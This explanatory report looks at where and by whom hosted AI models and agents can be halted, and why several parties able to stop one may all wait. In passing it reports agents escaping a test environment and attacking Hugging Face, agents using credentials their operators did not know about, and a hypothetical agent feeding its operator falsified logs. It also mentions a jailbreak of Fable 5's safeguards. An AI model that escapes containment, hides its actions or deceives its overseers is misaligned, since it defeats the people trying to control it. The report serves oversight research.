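# Who Stops an AI Model When Developers, Cloud Hosts and Regulators Could Each Do It

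## Where a hosted AI model can be halted, and who controls each point

A hosted AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, runs in a data center, and people use it over the internet without holding a copy. Several companies usually stand between the model and the person using it. The developer trained the model. The cloud host owns the data centers that run it, for the developer or for other customers. The deployer uses the model in its own product or work, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. Each of these companies can interrupt some part of what the model does, and governments have started to claim that power too. When a model causes harm, it is often unclear which of them should stop it.

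Two events in the summer of 2026 made it a practical question who can stop an AI model. In June a US export-control order led Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to withdraw two models from all its customers. In July agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, reports that American policymakers have since proposed requiring "AI kill switches" and that some of the proposals would let officials order their use. Powerful AI systems run across many computers at once, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains, so they have no single off switch.

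A halt is any act that stops all or part of a model or system from running or being used. A halting point is a place in the chain from power supply to user account where someone can carry out a halt. A halt requires both authority, the legal or contractual right to order it, and capacity, the technical means to carry it out. One party may have the authority while another has the capacity.

### One request and the companies it passes through

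Suppose an office manager asks an AI purchasing agent to reorder paper. An agent is a program that uses a model to plan steps and carries them out with tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment account. A software company, the deployer, wrote this agent and runs it on a rented server. The agent passes the manager's request to a developer's model, which runs on a cloud host's chips in another building. The model returns text instructing the agent to order forty boxes from a certain supplier. The agent then logs in to the supplier's website and places the order.

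When an AI model is used to buy something from a supplier's website, the model only outputs a request, and a separate program that holds the login makes the purchase. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, bases his account of halting on this distinction. Because the program is conventional software, someone can stop it by revoking a credential (a password or digital key), closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model outputs.

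Perez lists six points at which someone can halt a running agent. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges six responses as a ladder, from monitoring to cutting grid power. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), ask who the "intervention owner" is at each technical layer, meaning whoever has technical control of the switch there. The owner need not be the company that developed the technology.

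### The halting points in order

Accounts and credentials are the control points nearest the user. The deployer can close the office manager's account, the developer can close the deployer's, and the supplier can cancel the login that the agent uses on its site. A revoked credential stops working the next time a service checks it. Revocation is harder when an agent has started sub-agents to handle parts of a task, since each may hold its own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, down the whole chain of sub-agents. This works only for credentials that somebody knows about, and Colgan and colleagues report that agents have already acquired and used credentials, tokens and accounts unknown to their operators. An agent can also be halted by someone who has no authority to do so. In a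 case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger, who had changed a display name to match the owner's, told it to.

The deployer controls the next point, the connection between the program and its tools. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage computer systems, treats this boundary as the most important point of control. It places a gateway between the agents and all their tools. For every call, the gateway sends the agent's identity, the user, the tool and the arguments to a separate policy engine, which permits or refuses the call. Agents can automatically read data and draft changes for a person to review, but a person must approve direct changes to live systems. With such a gateway, the software company could let the purchasing agent look up prices but block the order before any money moved. Without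 one, Perez warns, a program that loses one tool may retry, substitute another or send the task through a different channel.

The deployer can also shut down the server that runs the agent's program, and so can the cloud host that rents it out. This can be very fast. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports Nvidia's claim that its reference hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds when the agent tries to leave its permitted boundary. The monitoring runs separately from the machine that hosts the agent. However, stopping the server leaves the model available to every other customer, and someone can restart the program elsewhere.

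Perez lists the model and its servers as separate sites, the first for stopping new output and the second for stopping the machines that answer requests. A halt at either site affects every program that depends on the service. The best published figure for the speed of a halt comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the control system fails. The system covers OpenAI's research workloads, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast the company could withdraw a model from paying customers. The decision can also take much longer than the halt. Under OpenAI's revised procedure, Axios reports, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Meanwhile, the purchasing program keeps running. If it has already received the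 instruction to buy forty boxes, it may still buy them, and if its designers allowed for a second model, it can send its next request to another developer's model.

Today, a halt at the chips is up to the cloud host or data center operator, which can disconnect one chip or all of them with equipment it already controls. Researchers have also proposed building the control into the processor. In a 2024 scheme from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, a chip would run only while it held a valid operating license. Perez observes that this reverses the default, because the chip stops unless someone renews its authorization. The speed of a halt would then depend on how often licenses came up for renewal. According to Axios, the think tank held that versions of the technology already exist and need hardening against tampering. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous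 AI Activities*, however, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) gave controls built into hardware their lowest readiness rating, for ideas that lack even a functional prototype. They saw no technological hurdle to restrictions at the level of the data center. The two views are compatible if chips already contain some of the security parts but nobody has assembled them into a working license system.

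A hosted model can also be cut off from the network. An operator can quickly block a single internet address or unplug its own equipment. Cutting off a facility whose operator will not cooperate is much harder, because it involves the transit providers that carry its traffic, the exchanges where networks meet and the building's landlord. Colgan and colleagues point out that the attempt fails if even one path is missed. Even after a complete disconnection, the machines inside keep computing.

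Electricity comes last on the Brown ladder because cutting it is the least precise and costliest response. It also may not work, because data centers have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that in July 2026 the department told East Coast data centers to switch to their generators to leave more grid power for air conditioning. Cutting power from outside therefore requires help from someone on site, and US law gives officials no quick way to order a shutoff. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that an agent might copy itself elsewhere in the time a court order takes. Perez adds that a sudden loss of power may corrupt the logs that investigators would need.

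| Halting point | Who controls it | Speed once someone decides | Narrow and broad halts | What keeps running | Site in Perez | Rung in Colgan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and credentials | Deployer, developer or the outside service that issued them | At the next credential check | One session; a whole company account | The program, on any other credentials it holds | none | 2 |
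| Tools | Deployer | Before the next tool call | One call; every tool | The program, which may find another route | 2 | none |
| Agent program's server | Deployer or cloud host | Milliseconds, by Nvidia's figure | One agent; the whole server | The model, for all other customers | 3 | none |
| Model and its servers | Developer, or a cloud host that sells the model | 35 seconds in OpenAI's research systems | One job; the whole model | The program, with instructions already issued | 1 and 4 | 3 |
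| Chips | Data center operator; chip maker or regulator under license proposals | Fast for a disconnection; at the next renewal for a license | One chip; a whole data center | The program, and copies of the model on other chips | 5 | 4 |
| Network | Data center operator, transit providers, exchanges | Fast for one address, slow for every path | One address; every connection | Computation inside the building | none | 2 and 5 |
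| Electricity | Data center operator, utility, grid operator | Delayed by backup power | One chip; a whole data center | Anything on generators or in other buildings | 6 | 6 |

The three accounts differ partly because they address different emergencies. Perez describes an ordinary deployment with its work spread over several firms, so he lists the agent's tools and the program's server as separate stopping points and leaves out the network. Unlike Perez's numbering, the Brown ladder gives an order of action. Each rung is for use when the earlier ones have failed, though the first, detection and monitoring, halts nothing by itself. Feldgoise and colleagues describe narrow and broad switches at every layer, so a later rung is not always blunter. For example, disconnecting one chip disturbs fewer people than withdrawing a popular model. The accounts also disagree about who controls the model's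 servers. Perez assigns them to the "model provider", which is right when the developer runs its own service but wrong when a cloud host sells access to the model on machines the host operates.

None of the halts on the list can recall the paper order once the supplier has it. Perez calls effects that outlast a halt the blind spot of stopping. They include messages already sent, payments made and records changed, and they must be undone separately.

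### Halting part of a system

Few emergencies require switching off a whole model. A graded halt stops only as much as the problem requires. A company can block one user, limit a feature, or withdraw the model from everyone. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets deployers halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account, according to Axios. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would similarly require developers to be able to suspend an identified pattern of use as well as shut a system down.

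The right grade of halt depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking internet addresses or restricting access to the model. An agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader halts at once, which need more coordination and cause more disruption to bystanders. Whoever orders a halt has to know where the incident originates, what the least disruptive measure to end it is, who controls that measure and how to reach them. Afterward, someone must verify that the halt worked.

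Halting a model for only some users or uses also requires a system that can distinguish between them. Anthropic could restrict Fable 5 by subject, using automated filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to withdraw both Fable 5 and a second model from everyone in June 2026 because it could not sort users by nationality.

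### Several clouds and released weights

Developers often sell the same model through more than one channel. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A customer who buys through a cloud has an account with that cloud, so they keep access when the developer closes accounts on its own service. Withdrawing the model completely means halting it in every channel, and where the cloud host operates the service, the developer depends on the host to act. If one channel is slow to shut off access, customers who have lost access elsewhere can move to it.

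Licensing can leave a developer with no way to halt its model. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model for private use, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines. The license governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware, so the developer cannot shut the agent down when it starts breaking into hospitals and utilities.

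When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and control is divided among several organizations. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by the founder of the Drupal web software project, describes the division: one organization creates the model, a repository such as Hugging Face distributes it, another team may adapt it, and a product builder connects it to data and tools. Each can halt something. For example, the repository can restrict further downloads, and the product builder can remove a tool. But no one can withdraw every copy already downloaded, and the original developer cannot see how people use them. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so copies may also run in places that are smaller and harder to find than the data center where the model was trained.

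One party can stop every copy of a model only before its release. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to limiting the release of dangerous models. A possible substitute is to make models that run only on specified hardware, so that they would be hard to use if the weights leaked, but Barnett and colleagues give this their lowest readiness rating.

### Waiting, no authority and no capacity

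A dangerous system can keep running for three reasons. First, a party with both the authority and the capacity to halt it may not act. The company behind the purchasing agent could suspend it in seconds, yet it might hold off because the evidence is thin, because its customers would complain, or because it expects the developer to step in. Second, a party may lack the authority. A cloud host may be technically able to disconnect a customer's server, but its contract may give it no clear right to do so on suspicion alone. Third, a party may lack the capacity. A developer whose licensed model runs on somebody else's machines could not stop the agent even if a court ordered it to.

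These reasons call for different remedies, but they can be hard to tell apart because authority and capacity can be split among several parties. Perez notes that even at a single site, a lasting halt may require permissions held by different parties, so no one party can carry it out alone even though the means exist. In his study of past AI incidents, missing authority was the more common obstacle for informational and economic harms, while missing capacity was more common for physical harms and incidents involving agents.

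Colgan and colleagues give four ways in which the earlier rungs of their ladder might fail. The developer might be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, which is a case of waiting. The parties might not agree quickly enough that the system is out of control, which is usually waiting too. The developer might be unable to act, or the system might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. In both of these cases, the developer lacks capacity. A capable system could cause all four failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. In the white paper's example, the agent feeds its operator falsified logs for weeks. The operator fits none of the three reasons neatly. It has a switch and the right to use it, but it does not know that anything is wrong, so it has not chosen to wait.

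## Why several parties able to act may all wait

A company with both the right and the means to halt a dangerous model may leave it running because other companies could halt it too. People tend to feel less obliged to act when others could, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Game theorists derive a similar result from incentives alone. Both fields have fairly strong evidence that individuals hold back, but much weaker evidence that whole groups fail to act as a result.

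### What bystanders do

The research grew out of the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. The New York Times reported that 38 neighbors had watched the attack and that none had called the police, an account the newspaper later admitted was grossly exaggerated. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) proposed that the situation held people back, rather than the apathy that commentators had blamed. Responsibility for helping, and any blame for doing nothing, falls entirely on a lone witness but is shared when there are several. A witness who cannot see how the others are reacting may also assume that one of them has already called for help.

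To test this, they put each of 72 students alone in a small room to discuss personal problems over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter claimed not to be listening. All the other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. In his second turn he began to choke and beg for help, and after about two minutes his microphone went dead. Some students believed only they could hear him, while others believed one or four other people could too. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

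| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported before the microphone went dead | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who believed they were alone with the victim eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those in the largest group ever did. The samples were small, so the 31% figure represents four students out of 13.

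The victim's chance of getting help differs from each witness's chance of helping, because any one of the witnesses can help. If each witness helps with probability *P*, independently of the rest, at least one of *n* witnesses helps with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. With the rates in the table, that gives about 85% for one witness, 86% for two and 84% for five. The extra witnesses almost exactly made up for each one being less likely to help, but help came later. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a single witness would have helped about half the time and a group of five not at all.

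The students who never reported the seizure were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. The researchers had the impression that these students were still undecided when the experiment ended, so a party can wait without ever having chosen to. In one variation, five students each believed that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward. All five reported the seizure, and no more slowly than the rest. The researchers suggested that expertise matters less for raising an alarm than for treating the patient.

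Later work found that the effect depends on the emergency. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from experiments with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which people recognize as real faster and more clearly, and when the bystanders knew one another. An earlier experiment, reported in *The unresponsive bystander* (Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues, 2006), found that when the danger was high, people were about as likely to help with another bystander present as when alone.

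Evidence from street cameras is more encouraging still. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten, and the more people were present, the more likely it was that someone did. Typically three or four people stepped in, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019), which also points out that police files miss conflicts that bystanders settle before the police hear of them. The finding about crowd size is compatible with the seizure experiment, because a larger crowd can contain more helpers even if each member is slower to help.

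The camera study has limits. PsyPost notes that it counted even a calming touch as intervention, that its cameras covered nightlife districts, and that a correlation with crowd size does not establish a cause. According to a Lancaster University release on Medical Xpress (2019), the researchers suggest that the rate of helping depends on whether there is any signal that a situation needs intervention, not on how dangerous it is. Everyone who can see a street fight gets that signal, but an AI agent's misuse of a credential may be apparent only to someone reading the right log.

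### The stop button at Davis station

An escalator is about as easy to stop as a machine can be, because the danger is visible and anyone may press the marked button. Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey, aged 40, fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, on the Boston subway. The moving steps caught his clothing and pulled it tight around his neck. Surveillance video shows more than a dozen commuters walking past, according to Braddish's *Escalator accident*. The first emergency call came after about 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), or about 20, according to Perez. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

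Every passer-by had the authority and ability to stop the machine, and diffusion of responsibility may partly explain the delay. But it requires people to believe that somebody else could act, and a rider passing at that hour may have seen nobody else nearby. Some people may not have understood what they were seeing. Perez adds that two riders pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on, which suggests that they were willing to help but did not think of the button.

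People did use the button in two later incidents. In June 2026, passers-by in neighboring Cambridge stopped an escalator that had caught a person's loose clothing, and rescuers freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). In July, the same escalator at Davis station caught a second rider, who escaped with a hand injury after the person ahead hit the emergency stop, the television station WHDH (2026) reported. By then the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. Three incidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference, but they are consistent with many people not having known what to press. If so, the remedy is to make the halting point known, which would not reduce diffusion of responsibility.

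### The volunteer's dilemma

Waiting can also be a reasonable choice for people who fully understand the danger. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed this in 1985 with a game he called the volunteer's dilemma. Each of *n* players decides whether to act or wait without consulting the others. If at least one acts, every player receives a benefit *b*, but whoever acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody acts, nobody receives anything. Each player would rather act than have nobody act, but would most like someone else to do it.

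The game has stable outcomes in which one player acts and all the others wait, but the players need some way to settle who acts. When they are identical and cannot talk, the natural solution is for each to act with the same probability, chosen so that no player can do better by changing its own strategy.

Let *q* be the probability that any one player waits. A player who acts is certain to end up with *b* − *c*. A player who waits receives *b* unless all the other *n* − 1 players wait too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1), so waiting is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) on average. At the solution the two choices must be worth the same, because otherwise everyone would pick the better one:

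*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1))

This simplifies to *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*. Each player therefore waits with probability *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)), and all *n* wait with probability *q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

Suppose that acting costs a quarter of what each player gains from it, so that *c*/*b* is 0.25. A player alone would always act. With more players, the results are:

| Players | Chance that a given player waits | Chance that nobody acts |
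|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | about 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | about 71% | about 18% |

Adding players makes the group less reliable, although any one of them could solve the problem. Whatever the size of the group, a player is willing to act only if there is a 25% chance that all the others will wait. The group fails if that player waits too, and each player waits more often as the group grows. The chance of failure therefore rises toward 25% but never reaches it. Lowering the cost of acting helps considerably. If it fell to an eighth of the benefit, five players would fail about 7% of the time.

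Suppose the costs are unequal, and halting a system costs its developer 10% of the benefit and the cloud host 50%. If both still choose at random, each must wait just often enough to leave the other indifferent between acting and waiting. The host then waits 10% of the time and the developer 50%, so the party with the higher cost acts more often. Few people would expect real firms to behave like that. Both firms can see from the difference in cost who should act, so a more plausible outcome is that the developer always acts and the host relies on it, which leaves no chance that both wait.

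That works only if each party knows the others' costs. A host that wrongly thinks a halt would cost the developer little may wait for a halt that never comes. *Dragon-Slaying and Ballroom Dancing* (Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff, 1984) analyzes a version in which players keep their costs private and can act at any time. The player with the lowest cost eventually acts, but only after a delay, because each player hopes that another's cost is lower. A party whose cost exceeds its own benefit never acts out of self-interest, even though it appears to be a potential rescuer.

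Laboratory tests support the theory's prediction that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but not its prediction that larger groups fail more often. Axel Franzen (1995), in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, found that about two thirds of players volunteered in groups of two, and between a fifth and about a third in groups of seven to 101. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but their larger groups failed less often. They explained this by assuming that players choose somewhat randomly, so that in a large group somebody is likely to volunteer even when waiting would pay better. When Diekmann tested unequal costs in 1993, the players with the lowest costs tended to volunteer, which common sense suggests but the random solution does not.

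In both the seizure experiment and these games, individuals did less when others were available. Neither shows that larger groups generally leave the job undone, and in the street recordings someone was more likely to help when the crowd was larger. If these findings carry over to AI, having several parties able to halt a system is more likely to delay the halt than to prevent it.

### When too many parties can halt

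In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone knows that action is needed, but often the parties are unsure. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) considers several well-meaning people who can each take a step alone and must each judge whether it would do good. The step goes ahead if even one of them favors it, so the most optimistic person decides. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge the step and take it.

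Suppose five companies could each shut down a harmless AI system, and each has an independent 10% chance of misreading the evidence as grounds for a halt. The chance that at least one halts it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single company. But if the system were dangerous and each company had a 60% chance of recognizing this, at least one of the five would recognize the danger about 99% of the time. Whether five deciders are better than one depends on how common dangerous systems are and how much harm a mistaken halt does compared with a missed one. The calculation exaggerates the problem if all five companies rely on the same faulty report, since their errors would then coincide.

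In the volunteer's dilemma, the party that acts bears a loss while everyone shares the benefit, so parties act too little. In the unilateralist's curse, no such loss deters anyone, and parties act too often. A cloud host that would lose a large customer by stopping a model is closer to the first case. A safety team that is held responsible for missed dangers but never for false alarms is closer to the second, and both may be involved in the same incident.

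Excessive stops are a problem even with escalators, because an abrupt stop can throw riders off their feet. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. London allows anyone to stop an escalator in an emergency but can fine people who do so without reasonable cause. When anyone can press the button, it is also hard to establish afterward who did.

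Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position share their information before acting and, if they still disagree, follow what the group would decide, for example by majority vote. But consultation takes time that a fast incident may not allow, and a rule that nobody acts without agreement gives each party another reason to wait. A brief, easily reversed halt reduces the conflict between consulting and acting quickly, because a mistaken decision does less harm and there is time to check the evidence.

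### Halts in 1,213 AI incidents

Perez provides the best available count of how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of reported harms and near harms. He developed his classification rules on 80 of its 1,480 incidents. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. He excluded incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

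| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company decided to withdraw or suspend the system | 76 |
| An agency or executive body ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system worked in real time | 32 |
| No stop, although one was available | 340 |
| No stop, for lack of legal authority | 506 |
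| No stop, for lack of technology | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, about 80% of the total. Of the 241 stops, far more were decided by people in institutions than triggered by an automatic switch. In 2016, for example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist posts. In 2021 California's motor vehicle department suspended a permit for testing driverless cars.

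The 80% figure comes from a database of things that went wrong, where a halt that prevented harm is unlikely to appear, so it is not the chance that a harmful AI system will keep running. Under the coding rules, a withdrawal after the harm was complete does not count as a stop. When a security robot ran into a small child at a California shopping mall in 2016 and then resumed its patrol, the incident was coded as having no stop, although the mall took its robots out of use within days. This rule is hard to apply evenly, and Perez does count Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

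The 340 incidents in which a stop was feasible but unused come closest to waiting, and they make up 35% of the 972 incidents without a stop. The count of 340 is much less certain than the total. The two models agreed on what stopped the system, if anything did, in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez also reviewed 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly from the harder ones, and changed the coding in five. The total of 972 is better supported, since 83% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically had no stop.

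Most of the disagreement was over whether a stop was available but unused, or missing. If an operator could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so, one coder may record the stop as available, while another may record legal authority as missing because nobody could compel the operator. The two models' labels differed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available, which works against his argument that the law is the main gap. The number of unused stops may therefore be too high. It may also be too low, since some of the 506 incidents without legal authority could involve a company that was free to halt its own system, and so had authority under the definitions used here, but did not halt it.

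The result also depends on a special rule for deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through online platforms. The instructions classed these incidents as lacking legal authority, on the ground that the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Perez used the rule to settle 78 disagreements between the models. If he had counted those 78 as unused stops, that category would have risen from 340 to 418. If he had counted them as technical gaps, the legal share of the missing stops would have fallen from 80% to 68%. The rule's influence was larger than these changes show, because the models had already applied it themselves, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps, the legal share would be about 41%, and missing technology would be the larger problem.

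The pattern for AI agents differs and depends less on deepfakes. Of the 35 incidents in which an autonomous system kept running because a possible way to stop it was missing, 30 lacked the technology and five lacked the legal authority. Most of these systems were vehicles and robots, and only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, so the numbers are weak evidence about a hosted model that works through online tools.

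The study does not record why anyone who could have stopped a model didn't. An operator may not have known about the harm, may have doubted the reports, may have wanted to keep the revenue, or may have expected another company to deal with it. Only the last of these is diffusion of responsibility. To show that diffusion was the cause, Perez would have to compare incidents in which only one party could have acted with similar ones in which several could, and he does not. He does cite an example from aviation that is a reason not to assume diffusion. Pilots have clear authority and the means to abandon a landing, and a rule requires them to do so if the approach is unstable, yet they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

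### From strangers to firms

Diffusion of responsibility should be weaker among firms than among the students in the seizure experiment. The students could not communicate, and Darley and Latané thought that communication might counteract the effect. A developer and a cloud host can telephone each other. They also have a continuing relationship and keep records that investigators can later examine, so each would find it harder to escape blame by saying that others could have acted. The weaker effect that the 2011 meta-analysis found among bystanders who were not strangers also suggests this, although knowing a friend is very different from having a commercial contract.

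Communication can also cause a new kind of delay. The students only had to report the emergency to someone in charge, but reporting a problem with an AI system does not stop it. The system may keep running because a cloud host that reports suspicious activity to the developer thinks it has done its part, while the developer assumes the host would have cut the connection if the matter were urgent.

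Contracts can make waiting less likely or more likely. A clause that names the party who must act solves the volunteer's dilemma, because the others can rely on that party. A clause that makes a firm pay for an unjustified interruption gives it a financial reason to wait. If no clause assigns the job, each side may sincerely believe that it belongs to the other.

Firms also differ far more in what they would lose by acting than players in the basic game do, and a firm that would lose little may be able to stop only some uses of the model. A deployer loses little by suspending its own agent, while the developer loses much more by withdrawing the model from everyone. The volunteer's dilemma also assumes that any one player's action is enough. When a halt works only if several parties each act at their own halting point, a firm that acts alone takes the loss and achieves little. It may then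 wait because it doubts that the others will act, rather than because it expects them to act in its place. If every firm is willing, more phone calls could quickly solve that problem, but telling one firm that it alone is responsible would not.

Responsibility is also divided within each firm. The engineer who notices a problem may have no authority to stop a profitable service, and the executive who has it may not see the evidence until later. Refineries have faced the same problem. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to give the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one, as Perez describes. In a firm without such a rule, several teams can see the same warning and each wait for another to act, as in the seizure experiment.

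AI failures may differ most clearly from ordinary emergencies in how obvious the warning is. Bystanders intervene readily when they can see that something is wrong. In realistic tests that Perez reviews, AI agents more often went wrong by drifting, one sensible-looking step at a time, than by openly resisting control. That ambiguity resembles the conditions in which people hesitate most, and it would delay even a firm that was the only one able to act. So to attribute a particular delay to diffusion of responsibility, an investigator would need evidence that a party recognized the danger, knew it could halt the system, and held back because it expected someone else to do so. Internal messages from the time could supply that evidence, but a list of the companies that could have halted the system would not be enough.

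## The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew both three days later under a government order. Both products use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to block the most dangerous of those abilities.

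The Trump administration and Britain's AI Security Institute both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The Commerce Department's tests found no significant concerns, according to a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). An executive order that President Trump had signed a week before the release asked developers to voluntarily submit new models for review but gave officials no formal role in approving a release.

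### Amazon's warning

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sold Fable 5 through its cloud business, AWS, and had been among the first companies to use an earlier Mythos model for security work. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of its part in the withdrawal. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a "jailbreak", a way around its safeguards, that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

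A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told POLITICO that the company was responding to an administration request for feedback, which makes the warning seem less accidental. Amazon has declined to give details. At least five other companies also raised concerns in calls to senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

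None of these accounts reports that Amazon asked Anthropic to suspend the model, or that Jassy asked officials to have it withdrawn. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether he expected export controls to follow.

### The 90-minute deadline and the order

Senior officials met on the morning of Friday, June 12. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at about 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but he did not agree to withdraw either model. A senior White House official told POLITICO that Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision".

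The two sides describe these calls differently. The same official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic denied that anyone had begged or even asked, and said there was only the deadline. Both speakers were anonymous and had a side to defend. In both accounts, officials wanted the models offline and Anthropic could have taken them offline but did not.

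The 90-minute deadline passed before 3 p.m. with both models still running. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a special license to supply either model to any foreign country or to anyone who was not a US citizen, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic withdrew both models in response to this order. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived and about nine hours after the first demand.

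### An order about foreigners that cut off everyone

The letter covered foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not require a general shutdown. But the letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so the company shut everyone out.

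A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realizing that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the halt was broader than the order's wording but matched its purpose.

The order's wording was still a poor fit for the danger officials described. A developer able to verify nationality could have complied and kept serving American citizens, any of whom might have used the same bypass. The order also covered Mythos 5, although its approved users already had a version with fewer safeguards and had little to gain from bypassing Fable 5's filters.

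A second reported motive better explains a restriction on foreigners. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign organization's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off that customer, a telecommunications firm, without any such threat.

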